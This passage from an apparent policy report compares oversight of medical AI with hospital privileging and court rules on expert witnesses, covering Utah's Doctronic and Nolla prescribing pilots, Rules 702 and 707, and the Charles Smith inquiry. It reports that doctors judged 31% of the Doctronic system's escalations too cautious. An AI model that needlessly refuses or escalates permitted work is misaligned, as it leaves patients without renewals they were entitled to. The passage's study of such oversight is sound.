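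The surgeon Jayant Patel went much further beyond what others had judged safe. In 2000 Oregon's medical board barred him from operating on the pancreas and liver, and required second opinions for other complex surgery. Three years later Bundaberg Base Hospital in Queensland, Australia, hired him. The Oregon certificate he sent to Queensland's medical board lacked the attachment listing his restrictions, and nobody asked for it. The Queensland Public Hospitals Commission of Inquiry (2005) found that hospital managers gave him interim privileges and that no committee ever examined his record. He then removed patients' oesophaguses in a hospital that was not equipped to care for them afterwards. Australia's High Court later quashed his manslaughter convictions, though he pleaded guilty to fraud over his registration and employment. Oregon's limits had no legal force in Queensland, but a privileging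 committee that checked with his previous employer would have learned about them before he operated there.

### The Doctronic agreement

Doctronic runs a medical chatbot and employs doctors who see patients by video. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules for a company to test a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The office, the company and the state's licensing division all signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement ran for 12 months. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the service in January 2026.

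The system can renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system checks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends renewal. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor.

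The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs and drug combinations. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes the diabetes drug metformin and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine. The same memorandum says that results such as those from kidney and thyroid tests can help a doctor decide whether to renew a prescription.

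Supervision loosens in three stages. Under the signed agreement, a doctor must approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample, which doesn't match the agreement.)

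Reports of the first threshold differ because the parties changed the contract, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The signed text sets the threshold at 250 patients across all drugs, while Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, gives it as 250 renewals for each drug class. Each group of medications now moves to the second stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The office also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

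The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the system but sets no pass mark. Utah's second pilot, in which a company called Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, does set pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

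### What the first results measure

In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and escalated 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations. For the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The doctors considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

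If doctors had judged every case at those rates, then out of 1,000 requests they would have accepted about 655 of the system's 720 recommended renewals and considered about 87 of its 280 escalations unnecessary. Overall, they would have agreed with the system about 85% of the time. The 65 or so disputed renewals are possible false acceptances, but a doctor's request for a blood test doesn't show that the renewal was wrong.

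A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate. This figure is biased upward because the second doctor could overturn an objection but never an approval. A fairer check would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor, without revealing the first doctor's decision.

Before the pilot, Doctronic had reported a much higher figure, 99.2%, from 500 urgent-care cases. State officials said that analysis helped inform their decision, according to Medical Economics (2026). The two figures measure different things:

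| | Urgent-care analysis | First five months in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnose a patient and propose treatment | Decide whether to renew an existing drug |
| What counted as agreement | The system's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's own plan | A doctor who read the information the system had gathered found renewal appropriate |
| Result | 99.2% | 91% of recommended renewals |

The drop from 99.2% to 91% therefore doesn't show that the system got worse. In the urgent-care analysis, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so treatment plans could match even when the diagnoses differed. That is plausible in urgent care, where rest and fluids suit many illnesses, but it is weak evidence that the system can judge whether a patient's kidneys can still tolerate a blood-pressure drug. In privileging terms, Doctronic supported its application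 with cases from a different procedure.

Both figures also come from people with an interest in the result. Doctronic's two chief executives helped write the urgent-care analysis, and the Utah reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare describes the Utah sample as small and reports that the state has begun an independent review.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who refill without one can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

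State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. That is a good answer for the first stage, but it doesn't settle whether the later stages will be safe, and the pilot is meant to test whether doctors can stop approving each renewal. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

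In its May 2026 memorandum, the office conceded part of the board's case. Doctronic's system has access to a patient's record of filled prescriptions, but may not have laboratory results or a hospital's discharge notes. Those records matter most in long-term illness, because the question is usually what has changed since the last visit. A patient who has developed kidney disease without knowing it will give the same answers as before, and the case will look familiar to the system if it lacks the test results that would reveal the disease.

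Even so, the office decided against making access to records compulsory. It pointed out that people approve many refills with equally little information. Covering doctors approve them in batches, and Utah pharmacists can issue an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. About a fifth of Utah adults have no regular doctor, so a strict rule would exclude many of the people who might benefit most. Patients who stop taking their medicine also come to harm. The office recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and that it note why any patient declines. This compromise is reasonable for an allergy tablet but weaker for a drug whose safe dose depends on a recent blood test.

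The memorandum proposed stricter terms for some riskier drugs. The system would have to ask about bleeding and planned surgery before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel. The patient would also need a doctor's visit at around 90 days and current laboratory results on file. Ticagrelor, which carries a similar bleeding risk, is on the permitted list, but the memorandum doesn't mention it.

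The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company claimed it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap. Under the agreement, patients can still sue. But the licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. The office therefore went too far when it publicly said that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched".

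From outside Utah, the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for stronger safeguards. Federal law is a separate problem because a state can't waive it. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

### First prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026, Utah extended AI prescribing from renewals to initial prescriptions. Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system examines photographs of an adult's face, assesses mild to moderate acne and prescribes a cream or gel. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It can't prescribe pills, and it must block or escalate cases in which the patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne.

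The system therefore can't invent a bizarre prescription, but it could mistake rosacea, which also causes red bumps on the face, for acne and choose an approved treatment for the wrong disease. A renewal starts from another clinician's diagnosis, but here the system makes the diagnosis itself.

Doctors approve prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and review them afterwards for about the next 500. To leave the first stage, the system's decisions must match the doctors' at least 95% of the time, and it must never miss a mandatory stop. A severe adverse event puts every prescription back under a doctor's review. Doctronic's signed agreement has no equivalent automatic step, although the office can end the agreement at any time.

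KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's chief medical advisor would already like to include patients as young as 13, and that he saw promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar quoted by TechTarget on the Doctronic pilot, warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted product with less scrutiny than it first received. A hospital would treat each of those uses as a new privilege, because skill at grading acne doesn't show that a practitioner can diagnose influenza.

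### What a run of clean cases proves

Suppose a system makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that *n* cases in a row contain no serious error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Clean cases in a row | Example | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
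|---|---|---|
| 2 | The urologist's proctored robotic operations | 78% |
| 100 | First stage of the acne pilot | 3.0% |
| 250 | First stage of the Doctronic pilot | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | Second stage of the Doctronic pilot | 0.3% |

A proctor has to judge technique because two good outcomes are very weak evidence about the failure rate, as the first row shows. The bound is the highest error rate that the evidence can't rule out, and the actual rate may be far lower. After 250 clean cases, the bound still allows for about 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. One serious error among the 250 would raise the bound to about 1.9%.

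The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the bound after 250 cases in which they found none doubles to about 2.4%. Utah's reviewers may miss serious errors because they judge each renewal from information that the AI collected, and may not realise what it failed to ask.

It also assumes that the cases are independent. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the system misunderstands one patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake on each of that patient's prescriptions. The amended contract counts prescriptions, so 250 cases can be weaker evidence than they would be if each came from a different patient.

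In its favour, the amendment counts each medication group separately. If 250 clean cases were spread evenly over the agreement's nine drug classes, each class would have about 28, and the bound for any one class would be about 10%. Requiring 250 in each group lowers it to 1.2%, but the groups may still be too broad. One class contains asthma inhalers, ibuprofen and the lupus drug hydroxychloroquine, so doctors could review 250 renewals in that class without seeing a patient with lupus.

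Finally, the bound applies only while new cases resemble the reviewed ones. Suppose the system makes serious errors in 0.1% of ordinary cases but in 10% of cases involving patients with advanced kidney disease. If these patients make up 2% of the reviewed cases, the overall error rate is about 0.3%, and the system has a nearly even chance of getting through 250 cases without a serious error. If a kidney clinic then starts recommending the service and their share rises to 20%, the error rate rises to about 2.1%, well above the 1.2% bound, even though the software hasn't changed. The clean run provides no bound for kinds of patients who were absent from the reviewed cases.

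### When supervision should start again

A new model version should restart supervision, just as it should prompt a retest under a licence. Doctronic's agreement instead provides for regular updates and for feeding clinical outcomes back into training, without restarting the count of supervised cases. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many escalations too cautious. That may be sensible, but the system would then approve cases it used to pass to doctors, and its earlier clean record would not be evidence of how well it handles them.

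Starting from zero after every small update would be expensive and might discourage companies from fixing known faults. A cheaper first step is to run the new version on the stored cases and have doctors read those where its decision differs. This can't entirely replace new supervised cases, because a new version may ask questions that the old one never asked, and the stored conversations contain no answers to them.

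Adding a new drug class should restart supervision for that class alone, just as a surgeon who adds a procedure doesn't need a proctor for the old ones. The amended Doctronic contract already works roughly this way for groups on the existing list. A drug added to a group that has already passed supervision needs its own supervised cases if its risks differ from those of the other drugs in the group.

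New patient groups are the easiest change to miss, because they can arrive without anyone deciding to admit them. The deployer can record the age, main illnesses and number of medicines of the patients in the reviewed cases, and compare each month's patients with them. When a group that was rare or absent becomes common, doctors can resume advance approval for that group until it has its own clean run of reviewed cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy plans to collect more data on specific patient populations as the pilot progresses, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Starting during the first stage, while a doctor still approves every renewal, would be more useful.

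## Courts that rule on each opinion before it is heard

A hospital privilege covers every operation of its kind until it expires, but expert witnesses have no such standing permission. In each new case, a judge can rule on each opinion they offer, and may let a witness answer one question but not another.

Witnesses may normally testify only about what they saw or heard, and the judge or jury draws the conclusions. Experts are an old exception and may give opinions. According to *Danger in deep water or just ripples in the pool* (2018), a review of the law written for psychiatrists, a coroner asked a surgeon as early as 1282 whether a man would die of an arrow wound. The exception is risky because jurors need experts on subjects they don't understand, so they have difficulty telling when an expert doesn't understand the subject either.

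### From objection to ruling

The side that wants to use an expert discloses the opinion before trial, usually in a written report. The other side can question the expert under oath and then ask the judge to exclude some or all of the opinion. The judge considers whether the expert is qualified, whether the method is reliable, and whether the method supports this particular opinion.

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test. The expert must have enough knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side offering the expert must also show that, more likely than not:

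- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The "more likely than not" standard applies to these conditions, not to whether the opinion is correct, so a judge can admit two experts who contradict each other and let the jury choose between them.

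Most of this test comes from three Supreme Court cases. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed an anti-nausea drug for their children's birth defects. Until then, many federal courts had admitted scientific evidence if scientists in the field generally accepted it. The Court made judges examine the method behind the evidence themselves. They can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it.

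In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. An electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. Even if the mouse studies were sound, they were weak evidence about an adult man with a much smaller exposure.

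*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's role from scientists to every kind of expert. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger, and an expert who had examined the tyre blamed a manufacturing defect. He had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and ten years' experience at Michelin, and the trial judge didn't doubt his qualifications. The Supreme Court accepted that experts can learn things by inspecting tyres, but it upheld the judge's decision to exclude his opinion because nothing showed that his method could reliably distinguish a defect from underinflation in that tyre, which was badly worn and had been punctured twice.

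Many judges kept admitting experts without checking all of this. They left thin data or a misapplied method for the jury to weigh, although the rule required sufficient data and a properly applied method for admission. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules therefore amended Rule 702 in December 2023. It wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the text and reworded the last condition to refer to the expert's opinion. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) is an insider's account by the committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its drafts.

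Capra had wanted the rule to forbid experts from overstating their conclusions. Other members feared endless arguments over whether a word such as "definitely" went too far, and the Justice Department said its own guidelines for forensic experts would deal with the problem. The compromise was an official note stating that "each expert opinion must stay within the bounds" of what the expert's data and method can support. The note also says judges needn't make a finding of reliability when nobody objects.

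### Why a good expert can still fail

The UK Supreme Court set out a similar test in *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016). Kennedy, a home carer, slipped on ice on her way to a client and injured her wrist. She called an engineer as a witness to explain how anti-slip attachments for shoes reduce the risk of falling, and her employer objected that he had no relevant expertise. The Court identified four considerations: whether the evidence will assist the court, whether the witness has the necessary knowledge and experience, whether the witness is impartial, and whether a reliable body of knowledge or experience supports the evidence.

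The Court drew on *R v Bonython*, a South Australian case from 1984. Chief Justice King wrote in that case that a judge must first ask whether an ordinary person could form a sound judgment on the subject without help, and whether the subject belongs to a body of knowledge organised or recognised enough to be reliable. The judge then asks whether the witness has learned enough about the subject, by study or experience. King doesn't mention impartiality in this passage.

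Neither the British nor the Australian list includes a separate test of whether the expert's method supports the particular opinion. British judges can examine this by requiring experts to explain their reasoning. In *Kennedy* the Court approved an earlier Scottish judge's remark that "what carries weight is the reasoning, not the conclusion".

Courts apply all these tests to a witness in relation to a particular question. *Danger in deep water or just ripples in the pool* describes a solicitor who was allowed to give evidence about handwriting in 1894 because he had studied old church registers as a hobby, and a drug addict who identified the drug he took. In other cases a professional qualification wasn't enough. One doctor could testify about a medical examination but not about the theory behind the scientific tests used. In *Pora v The Queen* (2015), the Privy Council rejected a forensic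 psychologist's assertion that a man's confessions were unreliable, but accepted another forensic psychologist's evidence that the man's foetal alcohol spectrum disorder might explain a false confession. Both witnesses had relevant training, but the rejected opinion would have decided an issue that belonged to the court.

Long experience doesn't exempt a witness from this scrutiny either. Werner Spitz had practised forensic pathology for more than 50 years and written a textbook when he testified for the prosecution in an Ontario appeal court's review of Stephen Truscott's 1959 murder conviction. He supported the original estimate of when the victim died. Cross-examination showed that he was relying on his own experience of how quickly stomachs empty, while newer studies had found much more variation. The court did not rely on his evidence.

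Ruling on each opinion before it is heard is a much finer control than a licence. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be deciding whether its tests support a particular answer to a particular user, however well the system does on average.

### Charles Smith

For more than a decade, Charles Smith was Ontario's leading expert on suspicious deaths of children. He worked at a famous children's hospital and testified in a commanding, dogmatic style. But he had almost no training in forensic pathology, the branch of medicine that investigates unnatural deaths, and later called his training "woefully inadequate". His mistakes contributed to miscarriages of justice against parents and other carers.

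Stephen Goudge, an appeal court judge, led the public inquiry into what had gone wrong. In *The Role of the Court*, a chapter of the inquiry's 2008 report, he describes four ways in which Smith strayed from his expertise:

| How Smith strayed | Example | What a judge would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| He left pathology altogether | A profile of the typical person who shakes a baby, including the likely time of day | The subject of the question |
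| He answered questions for a forensic pathologist that he personally couldn't answer | Whether a girl's wounds were dog bites | His own training and experience |
| He gave a cause of death based on something other than pathology | A conclusion drawn from non-medical information about the case | The facts behind the opinion |
| He speculated | A theory that no evidence in the case supported | Whether any evidence supported it |

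A judge who checked only the topic would have excluded the profile but probably missed everything else. Smith's evidence on dog bites resembles the hospital assistant's answer to the transplant patient. In both cases the question belongs to the right field, but the one answering has no proven ability in that part of it. A skin-cancer program could also reach a permitted conclusion from the wrong facts, for instance if it had learned to react to the rulers that dermatologists place beside suspicious moles.

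Several safeguards should have stopped Smith. The *Commissioner's Statement on Release of the Report* (2008), from the Inquiry into Pediatric Forensic Pathology in Ontario, attributes his status largely to a shortage of people with enough training and experience to challenge him. He worked mostly alone, and the officials responsible for overseeing him had weak powers and used them poorly.

Lawyers often let his credentials pass with little or no challenge. Experts at the inquiry had strayed outside their expertise mostly while testifying rather than in their written reports, often because a lawyer invited them to. A judge who had approved a report in advance could therefore still hear something different at trial. Patrick LeSage, a former chief justice of Ontario's Superior Court, recalled rejecting perhaps half a dozen experts in his long career because their conclusions had no basis. He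 admitted that he and the lawyers had often not questioned experts enough.

Canada's Supreme Court had also tolerated experts who testified outside their fields. In *R. v. Marquard* (1993), a specialist in child abuse testified about what kind of burn a child had suffered, and a burn specialist testified about how abused children behave. The defence hadn't objected to the questions, and the Court thought it would be "overly technical" to reject an opinion simply because it went beyond the area the witness had qualified in. It ordered a new trial for other reasons.

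Goudge recommended that judges define each scientific expert's subject precisely at the start of a trial and hold the expert to it. LeSage suggested that the judge specify which opinions the witness may give "and nothing else", then interrupt a witness who goes beyond them, preferably in front of the jury, even if the opposing lawyer does not object. Participants in the inquiry's discussions doubted that a judge could repair the damage later by telling jurors to disregard or discount what they had heard.

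The scope a judge sets for an expert's testimony has to be narrow to work. A scope of "paediatric forensic pathology" would still have let Smith testify about the dog bites. A judge who had asked about Smith's training might have set a narrower scope, but Smith could still have speculated within it. Goudge therefore also urged judges to exclude any scientific opinion that isn't reliable enough, whether or not the science is new. His proposals rest on the experience of judges, lawyers and scholars, not on a test of whether they reduce the number of unsupported opinions juries hear.

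### How often judges exclude experts

Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Psychological Assessments in Legal Contexts*, studied the tools psychologists use to assess people for court and how often lawyers challenge evidence based on them. They reviewed 364 tools that practitioners had reported using. Researchers had tested about 90% of these in some way, but only about 40% had generally favourable technical reviews.

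Lawyers challenged the evidence in 5.1% of the sampled cases, and about a third of the challenges succeeded, so judges excluded the evidence in fewer than 2% of cases. Only a little more than half of the challenges concerned the validity of the assessment, the part of the ruling most relevant to competence. Lawyers almost never challenged the scientifically weakest tools.

*Patent damages* (2025), by the consulting firm CRA, covers 159 federal rulings from 2024 on experts who estimate how much money a patent holder has lost. Judges excluded or limited the expert's testimony in about 46% of them.

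These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Neal and colleagues started with cases in which psychologists had used the tools, and most of those cases had no challenge. CRA counted only challenges that a judge had decided. Suppose lawyers challenge expert evidence in 51 of 1,000 cases and win 17 times. Judges have then excluded the evidence in 1.7% of the cases and granted 33% of the challenges. The 33% is the figure comparable to CRA's 46%, and the gap between them is fairly small, especially since CRA also counts partial victories.

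CRA's figures don't include the number of patent-damages experts who faced no challenge. Unchallenged experts are probably a smaller share in patent cases than in psychology, because a patent case can be worth millions of dollars and the opponent usually has its own economist who can find the flaws. A defendant who can't afford a second psychologist is in a much weaker position to find them.

Judges in patent cases rarely rule on an expert's qualifications. In 2022, by CRA's count, 85% of 150 decisions included a ruling on reliability or relevance, and only 9%, or about 14, included one on qualifications. Judges upheld 43% of the challenges to qualifications, or about six. Stricter qualification requirements for damages experts would therefore have done little to keep out most of the opinions that judges excluded.

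The 2023 amendment has made no clear difference. The exclusion rate was 49% in 2021, 41% in both 2022 and 2023, and 46% in 2024. Some judges wrote that they would have ruled the same way under the old wording.

None of these figures measures whether the judges were right. A court almost never learns whether an opinion it excluded was true, so nobody can calculate its rates of false acceptance and false refusal the way researchers can for a language model. The figures also omit opinions that lawyers never offered because they expected a judge to exclude them, and the rule may do much of its good by deterring such opinions.

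### Proposed Rule 707

A machine can produce something very like an expert opinion without any expert appearing in court. If an expert relies on the machine, Rule 702 applies to the expert. But a police employee who knows nothing about how a face-recognition program works might run it and present the match. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, explains that Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover this employee, who is not testifying as an expert.

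The committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. Under the proposal, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four conditions of Rule 702 if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments.

The proposed rule drew more than 70 written comments, which showed little agreement, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The Justice Department had argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative future need, as Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports. Some commenters also thought it was too early for a rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

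Neal and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful with the argument that there is no problem yet. Judges see a problem when a lawyer raises it, and lawyers almost never challenged the weakest psychological tools.

Other critics accepted the rule's aim but disliked its text. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" covered too much. According to the committee's hearing packet, a witness at a January 2026 hearing wanted standards written for machines, so that judges wouldn't have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-oriented legal group, argued that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The worry is plausible, because a rule about evidence without experts can look like permission not to call one.

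On 7 May 2026 the committee considered a redraft that partly answers this. It keeps the four conditions but refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the output must ordinarily bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

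The explanatory note attached to the redraft is more useful for AI oversight than the rule itself. It lists what a judge should usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
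- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system
- whether the other side has received enough information about how and why it works.

The second item limits each output to the system's verified domain. The hospital's blood-pressure assistant would probably meet this limit when answering a question about a common tablet for an ordinary adult. Its answer to the transplant patient would fail, even if correct, because nobody had tested the assistant on similar patients. The note also warns against "function creep", the use of a system for purposes its makers didn't intend.

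Under the redraft, a system whose reasoning nobody can explain would usually fail. It could still pass if an expert described how its developers trained it and showed through validation studies that it rarely makes mistakes. This exception is sensible because a large language model can write a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer, but the studies help only if they included cases like the one in court.

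The redraft differs so much from the published version that it would need another round of public comment, and the committee decided in May not to seek one yet. The committee above it, which must approve each stage, therefore had no Rule 707 text to vote on when it met on 3 and 4 June. In Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), an analyst said any version was at least three years from taking effect.

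The advisory committee discussed its AI proposals again with outside specialists in Boston on 15 October 2026. The meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, or convincing fabricated images and recordings, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. Even a favourable decision on Rule 707 at that meeting could only have restarted the approval process. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Ontario is moving faster, and its civil rules committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the text was due in November.

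### When nobody is there to object

Courts can examine each opinion individually because they hear few of them and the parties pay for most of the work. An AI service that received a million requests a day would need about 2,080 reviewers working eight-hour days to spend one minute on each. One minute is far too little time to judge a difficult medical question.

The larger difference is that a courtroom has an opponent who gains by finding flaws in the expert's opinion. In ordinary AI use, the company that offers the answer also decides whether to release it, and the user usually wants an answer and can't tell a good one from a bad one. If AI services copied the rule of admitting an opinion unless someone objects, they would let almost every answer through.

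Software would therefore have to raise most of the objections, using the methods described in the section on automatic checks. The committee's working draft on deepfakes suggests how to divide the work between a quick check and a more demanding one. A party who calls a recording fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they do, the other side must convince the judge that the recording is more likely than not genuine. For AI, a quick check could look for signs that a request is unfamiliar. If it found any, the system would have to withhold its answer unless the deployer's test records covered the case.

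This puts the burden of proof on the deployer, as Rule 702 puts it on the party offering the expert. The Cicero Institute's model bill has nearly the opposite default.

The deployer could do most of the careful judging in advance. A hospital committee could decide that the tests support answers for adults who take one of a dozen named tablets and have healthy kidneys and no transplant. Software would then only have to decide whether each new patient fits that description. This is somewhat less precise than ruling on each opinion, because two patients who fit the description may differ in a way the committee never considered. The approval would still be much narrower than one for "questions about blood-pressure medicines".

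To apply even this description, the software needs facts that the patient may not volunteer. A judge has a case file and two lawyers to point out what is missing, but the assistant may have only a single sentence about taking a tablet with food. Before answering, it would have to ask about kidneys and transplants or check the patient's record, and stop if the information was missing. Asking every patient six questions about a trivial matter would drive many of them away, so the hospital might require these checks only for drugs where a mistake could do serious harm.

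The check also has to come before the patient sees the answer, because a warning added afterwards has the same problem as telling jurors to forget what they heard. And it has to continue throughout the conversation. Smith gave many of his opinions outside his expertise in reply to follow-up questions, and a chatbot's user can likewise move from table salt to medical treatment without the user or the chatbot noting the change.

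Finally, someone other than the deployer should look for mistakes in the answers the check lets through. A hospital could pay an independent team to search a random sample of released answers for any that the tests didn't support. The team should also sample the answers the system withheld. Courts rarely find out what they lost by excluding an expert, but a hospital can have a doctor answer the same question and compare the two answers.

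## The duty to say "this is outside my field"

Courts also expect experts to say when a question is outside their competence, without waiting for an objection. The rule takes almost no effort to run, but it works only if the expert notices the limit and admits it. Developers are training language models to do the same, and a model can fail at either step.

### What experts promise

The best-known English statement of the duty comes from an insurance dispute. In April 1985 a ship called the Ikarian Reefer ran aground and burned. Her insurer refused to pay, alleging that people with a stake in the ship had arranged the grounding and fire, as Estates Gazette reports. In 1993 Mr Justice Cresswell found for the owner and listed seven duties of expert witnesses. *Ikarian Reefer*, from the Expert Witness Institute, a British professional body, reproduces the list in full. The Court of Appeal later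 reversed his verdict on the ship, but courts continued to use his list.

Two of the duties require experts to make clear when a question falls outside their expertise, and to call an opinion provisional if they had too little data to research it properly. If a pathologist lacks competence because she has never studied dog bites, a better-trained colleague could answer, but if she lacks data because she has only blurred photographs, no colleague could do much better.

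The civil court rules for England and Wales, published by the Ministry of Justice, now require both admissions. Every expert report must also state that the expert understands their duty to the court and has complied with it. A statement of truth follows, with a warning that a false statement made without an honest belief in its truth can lead to proceedings for contempt of court. The wording is harsher in criminal cases, where the Academy of Experts' *Experts Declaration Criminal* has the expert acknowledge that they could be prosecuted for wilfully stating something they know to be false or don't believe.

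These penalties target dishonesty. Charles Smith could have signed such a declaration in good faith if he believed he could recognise a dog bite. The signature is still useful because it makes experts consider whether the matter is within their field and leaves a record for any later disciplinary case, such as the Pool and Squier cases in the section on discipline.

Doctors have the same duty outside court. *Good Medical Practice*, the core standard of the UK's General Medical Council (GMC), tells them to recognise and work within the limits of their competence. The Health and Care Professions Tribunal Service, which hears cases against paramedics, physiotherapists and other health workers, gives its panels some of the responsibility. It warns them that evidence from outside an expert's field can lead to injustice, and tells them to make sure they don't hear any.

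### Why a disclaimer doesn't cure the fault

Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, argues that saying "this isn't really my area" isn't enough if the expert then answers anyway. The rules of evidence support this, because a witness who disclaims expertise on a question has given up their reason for being allowed an opinion on it. The jurors have also just heard the witness's qualifications, and probably can't set them aside for one answer.

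Satta wants judges to exclude trespassers they can recognise, lawyers to expose them in cross-examination, and jurors to give their testimony less weight. He thinks credentials and track record are often enough to identify trespassers, though they weren't enough to expose Smith.

Sometimes a disclaimer is the best an expert can offer. GMC guidance has told doctors that if a court orders them to answer a question outside their competence anyway, they should do their best and make clear that it is outside their competence. A disclaimer can also be harmless when the advice sends the listener to the right person, as when a family doctor says "I'm no dermatologist, but have someone look at that mole this week" without attempting a diagnosis.

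### How well people know their limits

Doctors' ratings of their own ability are poor evidence of it. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis et al., 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared such ratings with an outside measure of performance. Of 20 comparisons, 13 showed little, no or an inverse relationship, and seven showed a positive one. In several of the studies, the least skilled doctors and the most confident doctors assessed themselves least accurately.

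Feeling like an expert can even make people claim knowledge that nobody could have. For *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked 100 people to rate their knowledge of personal finance and their familiarity with 15 financial terms, including three invented ones such as "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more familiarity with the invented terms. The pattern persisted in another experiment, in which the researchers warned participants that some terms would be fake. They also gave some people an easy geography quiz to make them feel knowledgeable. Those people became more likely to claim they had heard of towns that don't exist, which shows that the feeling of expertise can itself cause false claims.

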